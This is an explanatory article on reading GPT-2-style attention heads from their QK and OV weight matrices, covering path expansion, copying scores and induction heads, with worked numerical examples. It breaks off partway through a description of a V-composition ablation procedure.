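# Reading what an attention head does from its QK and OV matrices

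## How an attention head becomes two matrices

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of fixed numbers that an automatic training process sets. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation those weights perform. Researchers often run a model on selected texts and look at what happens inside, but they can also read the weights directly. This second approach suits attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, because almost everything they do is matrix multiplication.

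*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each attention head amounts to two fixed matrices. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") scores which earlier words the head attends to. The OV matrix (for "output" and "value") determines what the head passes on from them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mathematics came from earlier work; their contribution was to use it to analyze how models work inside.

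### The residual stream

The model splits its text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many researchers in this field study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix, W_E, stores a column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the column for every token in the text. GPT-2 then adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

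The sum is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads that vector, computes an output from it and adds the output back in. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

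GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position without looking at other positions, so only the heads move information between positions. Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining its heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into 12 blocks, multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results gives the same vector, so one can study each head's contribution separately.

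### Splitting the head

An attention head writes to a destination position, using information from a source position that is either the destination itself or an earlier position. The column vectors x_dest and x_src are the residual vectors at these positions. The head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each compress a residual vector from 768 numbers to 64, and W_O expands 64 numbers back to 768.

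The head first forms a query, W_Q x_dest, and a key, W_K x_src. The score for that source is their dot product:

score = (W_Q x_dest)^T (W_K x_src) = x_dest^T W_Q^T W_K x_src = x_dest^T W_QK x_src

with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. The head divides each score by 8, the square root of 64, rules out positions after the destination, and applies a softmax over the sources that remain. This yields the attention weights A(dest, src), positive numbers that add up to 1 for each destination.

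Next the head forms a value, W_V x_src, for every source, takes the sum of the values weighted by attention, and multiplies by W_O. Matrix multiplication is linear, so W_O can move inside the sum:

output at dest = W_O Σ_src A(dest, src) W_V x_src = Σ_src A(dest, src) W_OV x_src

with W_OV = W_O W_V. The residual vectors and the attention weights change with every text. The two matrices do not. W_QK affects the output only through A, and W_OV plays no part in computing A.

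Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which they run a transformer without MLPs, save all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns fixed. Ignoring normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Some papers, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), write token vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product and swaps the transposes but doesn't change the content.

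For GPT-2 small the shapes are as follows.

| Matrix | Rows × columns | Role |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 768 × about 50,000 | token to residual vector |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 | residual vector to query, key or value |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | averaged value to residual vector |
| W_QK, W_OV | 768 × 768, rank 64 | the whole head, in two parts |
| W_U | about 50,000 × 768 | residual vector to logits |

Each product has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64, because everything the head handles passes through 64 numbers. A 704-dimensional part of the residual stream at the source therefore has no effect on the score. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that the four factors of all 144 heads have the full rank of 64, so both products also have rank 64. For some heads, the rank overstates how many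 dimensions are really used, because a few directions account for most of the weight. This effect is strongest in the output matrices.

### Why read the products

The entries of W_Q and W_K, taken separately, reflect an arbitrary choice. Multiply W_Q by 10 and W_K by one tenth, and no score changes. More generally, take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replace W_Q by M W_Q, and replace W_K by (M^-1)^T W_K. Then

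(M W_Q)^T (M^-1)^T W_K = W_Q^T M^T (M^-1)^T W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this as a lemma, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends it to heads with bias vectors, provided the biases change along with the weights. Transforming W_V and W_O in the same way leaves W_OV unchanged.

The arbitrariness can affect which heads engineers delete from a model. They sometimes rank heads by gradient size, that is, by how sensitive the model's error is to the head's weights, and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled W_Q against W_K head by head in a trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and completely reversed the ranking of 12 heads without changing any prediction. Kim argues that any measurement from one factor alone describes the representation and not the head. Conversely,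 any quantity that stays the same under all these changes depends only on the product, because two pairs of full-rank factors with the same product always differ by exactly one such M. Multiplying the factors together therefore loses no information about the head's behaviour.

Many later models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The rotation sits between W_Q^T and W_K, so the head has a different QK product for each distance between destination and source. Only some choices of M still cancel, such as plain rescaling. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so any change has to apply to the whole group.

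### Virtual weights and path expansion

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can also multiply the matrices of components in different layers. Suppose an early head writes W_OV x into the stream and a later head computes its keys from the stream. The later head's score then contains the later W_QK times the earlier W_OV, a single matrix that connects the two heads directly, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual weights" for such products of one component's output weights and a later component's input weights. These products show how directly the later component can read what the earlier one wrote.

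Path expansion does this for a whole model. Take a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP, and let t be a token written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, so that W_E t is the token's embedding. Multiplying everything out gives

logits at dest = W_U W_E t_dest + Σ_heads Σ_src A(dest, src) W_U W_OV W_E t_src.

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the logits. It involves no other position, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one. Every other term is the path from one source token through one head to the logits.

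Deeper models have more paths. With two attention layers of 12 heads each and the attention patterns held fixed, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer. Twelve such layers would have 13^12 paths, about 23 trillion, so a researcher has to pick which ones to look at. Attention scores expand in the same way. If o stands for what earlier heads have added to the stream, a later head's score is

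(x_dest + o_dest)^T W_QK (x_src + o_src),

which Yamagiwa and colleagues multiply out into four terms: one without any earlier head, one where earlier heads feed the query, one where they feed the key, and one where they feed both. A composition score condenses the virtual weights between two heads into one number, the size of the product relative to the sizes of its factors.

The expansion stops wherever a path enters an MLP, because the MLP's non-linear function cannot be multiplied out. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

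### From vectors to tokens

A single entry of W_QK still means nothing by itself. The residual stream has no preferred axes: one could rotate every vector in it, rotate all the matrices that read from it or write to it to match, and get the same behaviour from a W_QK with entirely different entries. Tokens, on the other hand, have fixed identities. So researchers multiply through to the vocabulary:

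expanded QK circuit = W_E^T W_QK W_E

expanded OV circuit = W_U W_OV W_E

The expanded QK and OV circuits are both tables with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. Row a, column b of the expanded QK circuit is the attention score from destination token a to source token b. Column b of the expanded OV circuit lists how much full attention to token b would raise or lower each token's logit. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is still at most 64, so it can be analyzed from its factors without being built. For example, its non-zero eigenvalues can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix. A copying score summarizes these eigenvalues for the OV circuit to estimate whether a head promotes the tokens it attends to.

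The tables describe a head completely only if the stream contains nothing but token embeddings. This is true at the input to the first layer of some small models. In GPT-2, the stream also contains position vectors from the start, and by the later layers it contains the output of many heads and MLPs. For a head in layer 9, the tables describe only its response to the part of the stream that still comes directly from the token embeddings.

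Entries of the QK table are comparable only within a row. A softmax gives the same result when the same number is added to all its inputs, so only the differences between a destination's scores affect its attention. Suppose one destination token gives three sources the scores 5, 4 and 4 (after the division by 8), and another gives the same sources 1, −3 and −3. The first destination has a higher score for every source, but it puts only 58% of its attention on the first source, while the second destination puts 96% there. The largest entries in the whole table can therefore include pairs of tokens where the destination hardly attends to the source. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

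The OV table has a different gap, since it doesn't show when the head is active. A column describes the effect of attending fully to a token. How much attention the token gets depends on the QK matrix and on the other tokens in the text, so a head may have a striking column for a token it never attends to. Some heads are also inactive much of the time. When nothing in the text matches, they attend to a default position such as the first token, where the value vector is small, and write almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot attention multiplied by the length of the value vector, which requires running the model.

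### Layer normalization

The derivation leaves out one step. Before a block reads a residual vector x, GPT-2 applies layer normalization:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / spread(x) + β

Here mean(x) is the average of the vector's 768 entries, and spread(x) is their standard deviation. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors set during training, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

The neighbouring weights can absorb most of layer normalization. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix C, and applying the gain is multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, so W_Q LN(x) equals W_Q D C x / spread(x) + W_Q β. Folding replaces W_Q with W_Q D C, moves W_Q β into the query bias, and does the same for keys and values, without changing the model's outputs. The division by the spread cannot be folded because the spread differs from vector to vector, so it remains as a scaling that varies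 with the text and appears in no weight matrix.

W_QK also omits the query and key biases. The key bias adds the same amount to every score for a given destination, so the softmax cancels it. The query bias adds a term that depends on the source, b_Q^T W_K x_src, so it can make a head favour certain tokens whatever the destination.

Folding first can change the reading a good deal. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the connections between heads in GPT-2 small by composition score, then folded the normalization, centred the weights that write to the stream, and ranked the connections again. These changes left the model's outputs the same, but only 16 connections appeared in the top 60 both times. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this research, long did the folding by default. Version 3.0, from April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks otherwise,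 and the old loader was removed in September. Two researchers reading the same head may therefore start from different matrices.

### Checking a reading against the running model

A reading made without inputs may not predict what the head does on real inputs. The matrices define a response to every possible vector of 768 numbers, but a running model produces only some of these vectors. Real residual vectors cluster in certain directions, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, while a summary such as the overall size of a matrix weights all directions equally. Later layers may also leave what a head writes unused, or cancel it. Researchers therefore test these readings by intervening in the model while it runs.

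Ablating a component means replacing its output and measuring how the model's predictions change. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text. Zeros are the crudest option because they can push the model into a state unlike any it normally reaches, and the predictions may get worse for that reason rather than because information was lost. Ablating a head measures whether a behaviour depends on it. That depends on how often the head attends to anything relevant, how large its output is compared with the rest of the residual stream, and whether any later component uses that output. None of these can be read from W_OV.

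In activation patching, the researcher takes an activation from one run of the model, inserts it into another, and observes how the answer changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, moving one MLP output between two prompts changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". If the prompts differ in only one respect, the experiment shows whether information about that difference passes through the patched component. When the weights show that a head can carry a kind of information, patching can show whether it did so on these prompts.

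An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component. Path patching changes a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the input to one later head. This separates the head's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effects through other components. Path patching is also the natural test of virtual weights. A large product of two heads' matrices means that the later head could read the earlier one's output, and path patching measures whether the model's output depends on that connection.

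The results of these experiments are established only for the prompts tested, and good prompts with good counterparts take considerable work to design. Also, when researchers ablate a head, later components sometimes change their output and make up for part of the head's missing contribution, which is called self-repair. An ablation with little effect is therefore weak evidence against a weight reading until someone has checked for self-repair.

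## Copying heads in a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues trained a one-layer model with 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each and no MLP. The expanded QK and OV tables suit this model well because its heads read only token embeddings. Position information enters only the queries and keys, so what a head passes on from a source depends only on the source token. Layer normalization at the heads' input doesn't complicate the tables either. Each vector the heads read is the embedding of a single token, so one can normalize the whole embedding matrix in advance and use the result as W_E.

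### Skip-trigrams

In this model, a head's effect on a prediction involves three tokens: the source it attends to, the destination it attends from, and the next token whose logit it changes. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram and write it "source … destination next", where the dots stand for any text in between. To find a head's skip-trigrams, they picked a source token, then looked up the destination tokens with the highest scores for it in the QK table and the next tokens whose logits it raises most in the OV table.

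"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that heads in one-layer models mostly copy. In one example, the source is "lambda", the destination is "$\", which introduces a symbol in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the next token is "lambda" again. The OV table makes an attended token raise its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK table limits this copying to destinations where the token could plausibly come next.

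Some of the copying is less direct. The model's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the front of a word, so " Ralph" is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the name splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token. This copies the name even though " Ralph" and "alph" are different tokens. Other skip-trigrams don't involve copying, such as "Israel … K nes", which links Israel to the name of its parliament, the Knesset.

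Elhage and colleagues chose these sources because they were interesting, though they also published the largest entries unselected. Finding the destinations that score a source highest requires care, because it involves comparing different rows of the QK table, which have no common scale. A small entry also doesn't show that the model lacks a skip-trigram, because another head may already implement it.

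### Errors from splitting the table in two

A head boosts a next token by the product of its attention, which depends on the source and destination tokens, and its OV entry, which depends on the source and next tokens. It therefore can't store a full table of skip-trigrams, which would have a separate entry for every combination of source, destination and next token.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Suppose that "in" and "at" each put half their attention on "keep", and that full attention to "keep" would raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each. The head then adds 2 to both logits after either word, because the destination can change the size of the boost but not which words receive it. A head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

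The rest of the model can reduce this error. The direct path from the current token to the logits can make "mind" more likely after "in" whether or not "keep" came earlier, and two heads could handle one phrase each. Elhage and colleagues think using a single head for both phrases is probably a net benefit to the model, but they also call the result a bug, and they often found such bugs in the expanded weights. They did not measure how much the bugs reduce the model's accuracy.

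The softmax causes a different problem, because it divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in a text. A source that scores 3 higher than each of nine other tokens gets 69% of the attention. Adding a second token with the same high score reduces the first one's share to 41%, and its boost to the next token shrinks in proportion. The size of a skip-trigram's effect therefore depends on tokens outside it.

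This competition also lets a one-layer model do things that no fixed table of skip-trigrams can. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small models on a simplified version of sentences like "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The model sees two of six possible names, then one of the two again, then a marker, and must predict the name that appeared only once.

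To see why a fixed table fails, suppose that every occurrence of a name adds d to its own logit and o to the logit of each other name, regardless of position. After the names A, B and B, the correct answer A has a logit of d + 2o, the repeated name B has 2d + o, and an absent name C has 3o. A's logit is higher than B's only if o is larger than d, and higher than C's only if d is larger than o, so it can't be the highest. Letting the entries differ from name to name doesn't help, because averaging a successful table over all ways of relabelling the names would give a successful table of this form.

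Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Its attention weights varied with the names in the text, and it could also use their positions. Without position embeddings, the same architecture reached only about 70% accuracy, so position contributed a good deal. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50% because the head attended to both about equally. Its OV table did copy, since each name strongly raised its own logit.

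### What a positive eigenvalue means

An OV table is too large for anyone to read in full. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression. They understand the algorithm, but it is far too large to hold in mind. They therefore looked for a number that would show whether a head copies.

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. The expanded OV circuit W_U W_OV W_E maps a combination of tokens to a combination of logits, each with one number per vocabulary entry. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that attending to some weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination.

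Take an invented head with a vocabulary of four words: "he", "his", "she" and "her". Attending to either masculine word raises both masculine words by 1 and lowers both feminine words by 1. Attending to a feminine word does the opposite. As a matrix, with the words in that order,

G = [[1, 1, −1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [−1, −1, 1, 1], [−1, −1, 1, 1]].

The vector v = (1, 1, −1, −1) gives Gv = (4, 4, −4, −4), so v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The other three eigenvalues are 0. In general, an eigenvector with entries of both signs describes two sets of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to tokens in one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other. The sets may be broad, such as singular and plural words, or narrow, such as different capitalizations of one word.

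The copying score combines all the eigenvalues:

copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

If every non-zero eigenvalue is positive, the score is 1, and if every one is negative, it is −1. Many eigenvalues are complex, but the score is still real because the entries of the OV table are real, so complex eigenvalues come in pairs a + bi and a − bi, whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. Each pair adds 2a to the numerator and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator, so a large imaginary part pulls the score towards 0. This is reasonable, because complex eigenvalues come from rotations, which turn a combination of tokens into a different one. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the library, gives this interpretation and calls the formula "a bit of a hack" that works well in practice.

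A random matrix should score close to 0. The nearest well-studied case is the Ginibre matrix, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. On average, it has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. The theory doesn't strictly apply to an OV circuit, which is a product of several matrices. But Elhage and colleagues found that before training, the eigenvalues of their model's OV circuits looked much like those of a Ginibre matrix.

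Chance alone would rarely produce a high score. In a 64 × 64 Ginibre matrix whose entries have variance 1, the sum of the eigenvalues typically differs from zero by about 8, and their absolute values add up to about 340. The score therefore typically differs from zero by only about 0.02.

### From 50,000 dimensions to 64

Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix directly would be very slow, but the OV circuit passes through the head's 64 dimensions. Group its factors as

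W_U W_OV W_E = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E) = AB,

where A is 50,000 × 64 and B is 64 × 50,000. In the opposite order, the product BA is only 64 × 64, and it has the same non-zero eigenvalues. To see this, suppose that ABv = λv and λ isn't zero. Multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, with eigenvector Bv. (Bv can't be zero, because then ABv would be zero as well.) The same argument works in the other direction.

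The remaining eigenvalues of AB, nearly 50,000 of them, are zero, so they add nothing to either sum in the score. The small matrix is W_V W_E W_U W_O. Its middle part, W_E W_U, is the same for every head and has to be computed only once. TransformerLens uses this method to compute the full-vocabulary scores of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small within a few seconds.

### Ten of twelve heads

By this score, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy to a significant degree. Elhage and colleagues read parts of the expanded weights and came to the same conclusion. They don't report removing the copying heads to see how much worse the predictions get.

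The missing experiment matters less here than it would in a deep model. For a given attention pattern, the OV table is exact, except that a final normalization may rescale the logits, and no later layer can cancel what a head writes. If a head attends to a token whose column in the table has a positive entry for that same token, the head raises that token's logit. The table doesn't show how often this happens on real text, because it doesn't determine where the head attends. Some heads in these models, for instance, attend mainly by position.

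Researchers can also measure copying while the model runs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) does so on sequences of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones. In random text, a head can't appear to copy just because certain words often recur together. This approach is useful in deeper models because it tests the head on the vectors it actually receives. However, the result covers only the sampled tokens and is weak evidence of how the head behaves on ordinary text.

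### A perfect score without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. A matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. The following two-token table is an illustration, not a measured head, and it ignores layer normalization, which would change the numbers:

M = [[−1, −3], [2, 4]]

The diagonal entries add up to 3 and the determinant is (−1)(4) − (−3)(2) = 2, so the eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0. They are 1 and 2, so the copying score is (1 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 1, the highest possible.

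Column 1 shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 2. Attending to the second token lowers the first token's logit by 3 and raises the second's by 4. So this head favours the second token whichever one it attends to.

The eigenvectors explain how this can happen. They are (3, −2) for the eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 2, and they point in nearly the same direction, only about 11 degrees apart. The first token, (1, 0), equals (3, −2) minus twice (1, −1). In that sum, two fairly large vectors almost cancel. M leaves the first vector alone and doubles the second, which upsets the balance:

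M(1, 0) = (3, −2) − 2 × (2, −2) = (−1, 2).

A matrix with real, perpendicular eigenvectors and no negative eigenvalues never gives a token a negative effect on itself, but nothing in training forces an OV circuit to have perpendicular eigenvectors. Elhage and colleagues still treat a high score as strong evidence of copying, because it is improbable by default and agreed with their other checks. For M, the score correctly indicates copying only on average over tokens, since the effects on the diagonal are −1 and 4, which have a positive mean.

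### Other measures of copying

The diagonal of the OV table gives each token's effect on its own logit, so the simplest alternative is to count the positive diagonal entries. Elhage and colleagues found that most are positive. Unlike a single score, the diagonal also shows which tokens the head fails to copy. But attending to a token with a positive entry doesn't necessarily make that token more likely. If a column adds the same positive amount to every logit, its diagonal entry is positive, but the softmax cancels the effect. The copying score has the same flaw, since a head that adds 1 to every logit whatever it attends to gets the maximum score of 1 without changing any probabilities. Subtracting each column's average first removes this case.

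A stricter test is to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, which a matrix with constant columns can't pass. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies this test to a one-layer model with a single head, whose tokens are numbers. Every number above 5 raises its own logit the most. The smallest numbers fail, but the head attends to them least because it attends more to larger numbers. The copying score would have averaged these exceptions in with the other tokens.

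The strict test misses heads that copy something broader than a token. In models slightly larger than this one, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms. The invented gender head is similar. Its "he" raises "his" as much as it raises itself, so no word is its own single top output. Requiring only that a token be among the k tokens it raises most allows for variants in spacing and capitalization, but a category such as plural nouns has thousands of members, far more than any sensible k. The copying score detects the gender head but can't distinguish it from a head that copies individual words. The top-output test also checks the wrong entry for " Ralph" and "alph", because the token that should rise is not the source token.

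The trace links these measures because it is the sum of the diagonal entries and also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the numerator of the copying score. Without the score's denominator, the trace depends on the size of the weights, so a large trace may come from large weights rather than from a head that mostly copies. Tokens with long embedding and unembedding vectors can also dominate the trace.

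| Measure | M | Gender head G | Head that adds 1 to all four logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Positive diagonal entries | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Tokens that are their own single top output | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting false statements by models that look up documents before answering, uses the trace to estimate the share of positive eigenvalues. The stated reason is that finding the eigenvalues of such large matrices takes a lot of computation. The 64 × 64 shortcut avoids most of that computation. The estimate can also be wrong, since eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 have a positive sum although three of the four are negative.

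*ReDeEP* calibrates the estimate with Gershgorin's theorem, which says that every eigenvalue lies in at least one of a set of discs in the complex plane. Each row gives one disc, centred on the diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. For M, the discs cover −4 to 2 and 2 to 6 on the real line, so they don't determine the sign of the smaller eigenvalue. In an OV table, each radius is a sum over about 50,000 entries, so few discs are likely to be small enough to determine a sign.

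### Negative eigenvalues

A negative eigenvalue means that a head reads some combination and writes its opposite. The effect depends on where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mostly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV, the matrix without the embedding and unembedding. They suggest, but do not establish, that these heads delete information by reading what an earlier component wrote at that position and adding its negative, which would free those dimensions of the residual stream for other uses. They add that a head may do this only in some contexts.

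A head with negative eigenvalues in its expanded OV circuit tends to make the earlier tokens it attends to less likely to come next. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head of this kind in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of nearly every token it attends to.

A head that scores between the extremes can combine both kinds of behaviour. In Adhikari's two-head model, the first head has only positive eigenvalues and scores 1. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are positive and the other half are complex with negative real parts, but its score of 0.55 looks like moderate copying.

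Adhikari also ran the model and compared each head's output with the directions of the two names. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the two directions, so it raised both names. The second head's output was closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. Together, the two outputs therefore favour the correct name, and much of the second head's contribution is to lower the incorrect one.

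## Induction heads in two-layer models

A head in a one-layer model can't take into account which token came before the source it attends to, so it can't find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that came next will follow again. Doing this would help a great deal with repeated names and phrases. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models without MLPs do it with pairs of heads, and they called the second head an induction head. They identified these heads largely from the weights, and later researchers have checked this kind of reading by intervening in running models.

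### The mechanism, step by step

A text about a family called Dursley contains the token sequence "D", "urs", "ley", "and", "D". The next token should be "urs". We write e_D for the embedding of "D", and likewise for the other tokens, and we ignore normalization and all but two heads.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head, meaning each position attends to the one before it. If P is its OV matrix, the head adds the following vectors to the residual stream.

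| Position | Token | Vector from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | (no earlier token) |
| 2 | urs | P e_D |
| 3 | ley | P e_urs |
| 4 | and | P e_ley |
| 5 | D | P e_and |

Position 2 now holds e_urs + P e_D. P puts the earlier token in a different part of the stream from the position's own token, so a later head can distinguish "the token here is D" from "the token before this one was D".

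The second-layer head is the induction head. When it attends from position 5, its score for position 2 is

(e_D + P e_and)^T W_QK (e_urs + P e_D).

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The induction head relies on e_D^T W_QK P e_D, which compares the current token with the token before the source. To favour matches between any two identical tokens, the table

W_E^T W_QK P W_E

needs larger entries on its diagonal than elsewhere in each row. It is the QK counterpart of a copying OV table. Position 2 is the only position whose previous token was "D", so the head attends there.

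The head then copies the token at position 2, "urs". Its expanded OV circuit raises the logit of the token the head attends to, so "urs" becomes more likely. If no earlier position matches, the head attends to the first token by default.

In a long text, the matching position needs a much higher score than the others to get most of the attention. If there are 500 positions and the other 499 have equal scores, a match that scores 6 higher gets 45% of the attention, and one that scores 9 higher gets 94%.

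An induction head should also work on sequences that never occur in ordinary text because, unlike a one-layer copying head, it doesn't depend on learned statistics about which tokens follow which.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tested whether one-layer models lack induction heads only because their keys contain nothing about the previous token. The experiment replaced each key k_j with a mixture of neighbouring keys, α k_j + (1 − α) k_(j−1), where α was learned for each head. With this change, one-layer models abruptly became better at using earlier text during training, which never happens in ordinary one-layer models. Two-layer models improved in the same way, but earlier in training than usual.

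*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also describes a second way to build an induction head. A head in an earlier layer attends from the current "D" to the previous "D" and copies the previous "D"'s position, here position 1. The induction head uses this position in its query to attend to the token one position later. This method requires position information in the residual stream, so it can't work in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which add position information only to queries and keys. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports evidence of this method in GPT-2.

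### Composition scores

The two routes use different kinds of composition. In K-composition, an earlier head's output feeds a later head's keys, as P e_D does above. In Q-composition, it feeds the queries. In V-composition, it feeds the values, so it changes what the later head passes on rather than where it attends. For example, the induction head's output from position 2 includes W_OV P e_D as well as W_OV e_urs. If the extra term were large, the head would pass on information about "D" along with "urs".

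Elhage and colleagues measure each kind with a ratio of matrix sizes. With (1) for the earlier head and (2) for the later one, the scores are

Q-composition = ‖W_QK(2)^T W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

K-composition = ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

V-composition = ‖W_OV(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_OV(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Q-composition needs the transpose because the query multiplies W_QK on the left and the key multiplies it on the right.

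Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes it easier to see what the ratio measures. It writes a matrix as a weighted sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Let v_i be the directions that the later head's keys read, with weights s_i, and let u_j be the directions that the earlier head writes, with weights r_j. Then

(K-composition)² = Σ_ij s_i² r_j² (v_i · u_j)² / (Σ_i s_i² Σ_j r_j²).

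The squared score is thus a weighted average of the squared cosines between every direction read and every direction written. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so two unrelated heads should score about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for a width of 768. The number of dimensions inside each head does not affect this result.

Because the score is an average over pairs, two heads that match perfectly along only one direction can score below this baseline. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions with equal weight. If the later head reads exactly the 64 directions that the earlier one writes, 64 of the 4,096 pairs match and the score is 0.125. If they share one direction and the rest are perpendicular, only one pair matches and the score is 0.016, less than half the value for random heads. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) avoids this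 problem by measuring the cosine between the two best-aligned directions in the two subspaces. Researchers working on GPT-2 small have fixed the score in other ways, using SVD and a comparison of subspaces called the projection kernel.

Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes before plotting their results. They found that most pairs of heads compose much less than random matrices would. This is possible because each head uses only a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use parts that barely overlap.

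### Finding the heads from their weights

In the original plot of these scores for the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the only clear pattern was that several second-layer heads had high K-composition with the same first-layer head. That first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two places back.

The plot showed which heads to examine but not what they do. A norm has no sign, so a head with a high score could attend to matching tokens, avoid them, or relate tokens in some other way. The attention patterns on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* suggested induction. Elhage and colleagues then ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

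If the proposed mechanism is right, the QK term W_E^T W_QK P W_E should match tokens with themselves, and the OV circuit W_U W_OV W_E should copy them. Elhage and colleagues computed the copying score, which measures how positive a matrix's eigenvalues are, for both matrices in every head. When they plotted one score against the other, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are high.

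They considered whether this argument is circular, because they had picked these heads for their high K-composition and half of the test concerned the K-composition term. They answered that a large term need not have positive eigenvalues. For example, multiplying P by −1 leaves the composition score unchanged but reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. Selecting heads by the size of this term also gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in their OV circuits. The test could therefore have failed. Even so, high copying scores show matching and copying only on average over tokens.

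### Removing V-composition

Elhage and colleagues had ignored V-composition because its scores were low, but small contributions from all 144 pairs of heads might add up, so they checked this with an ablation.

When two heads compose through values, the result behaves like an additional head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, A(2)A(1), and its OV matrix is W_OV(2) W_OV(1). Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. One can't simply set its output to zero, because the model never computes that output separately. Their method runs the model several times instead:

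1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output but add zero to the residual stream in its place. The predictions now come only from the direct path.
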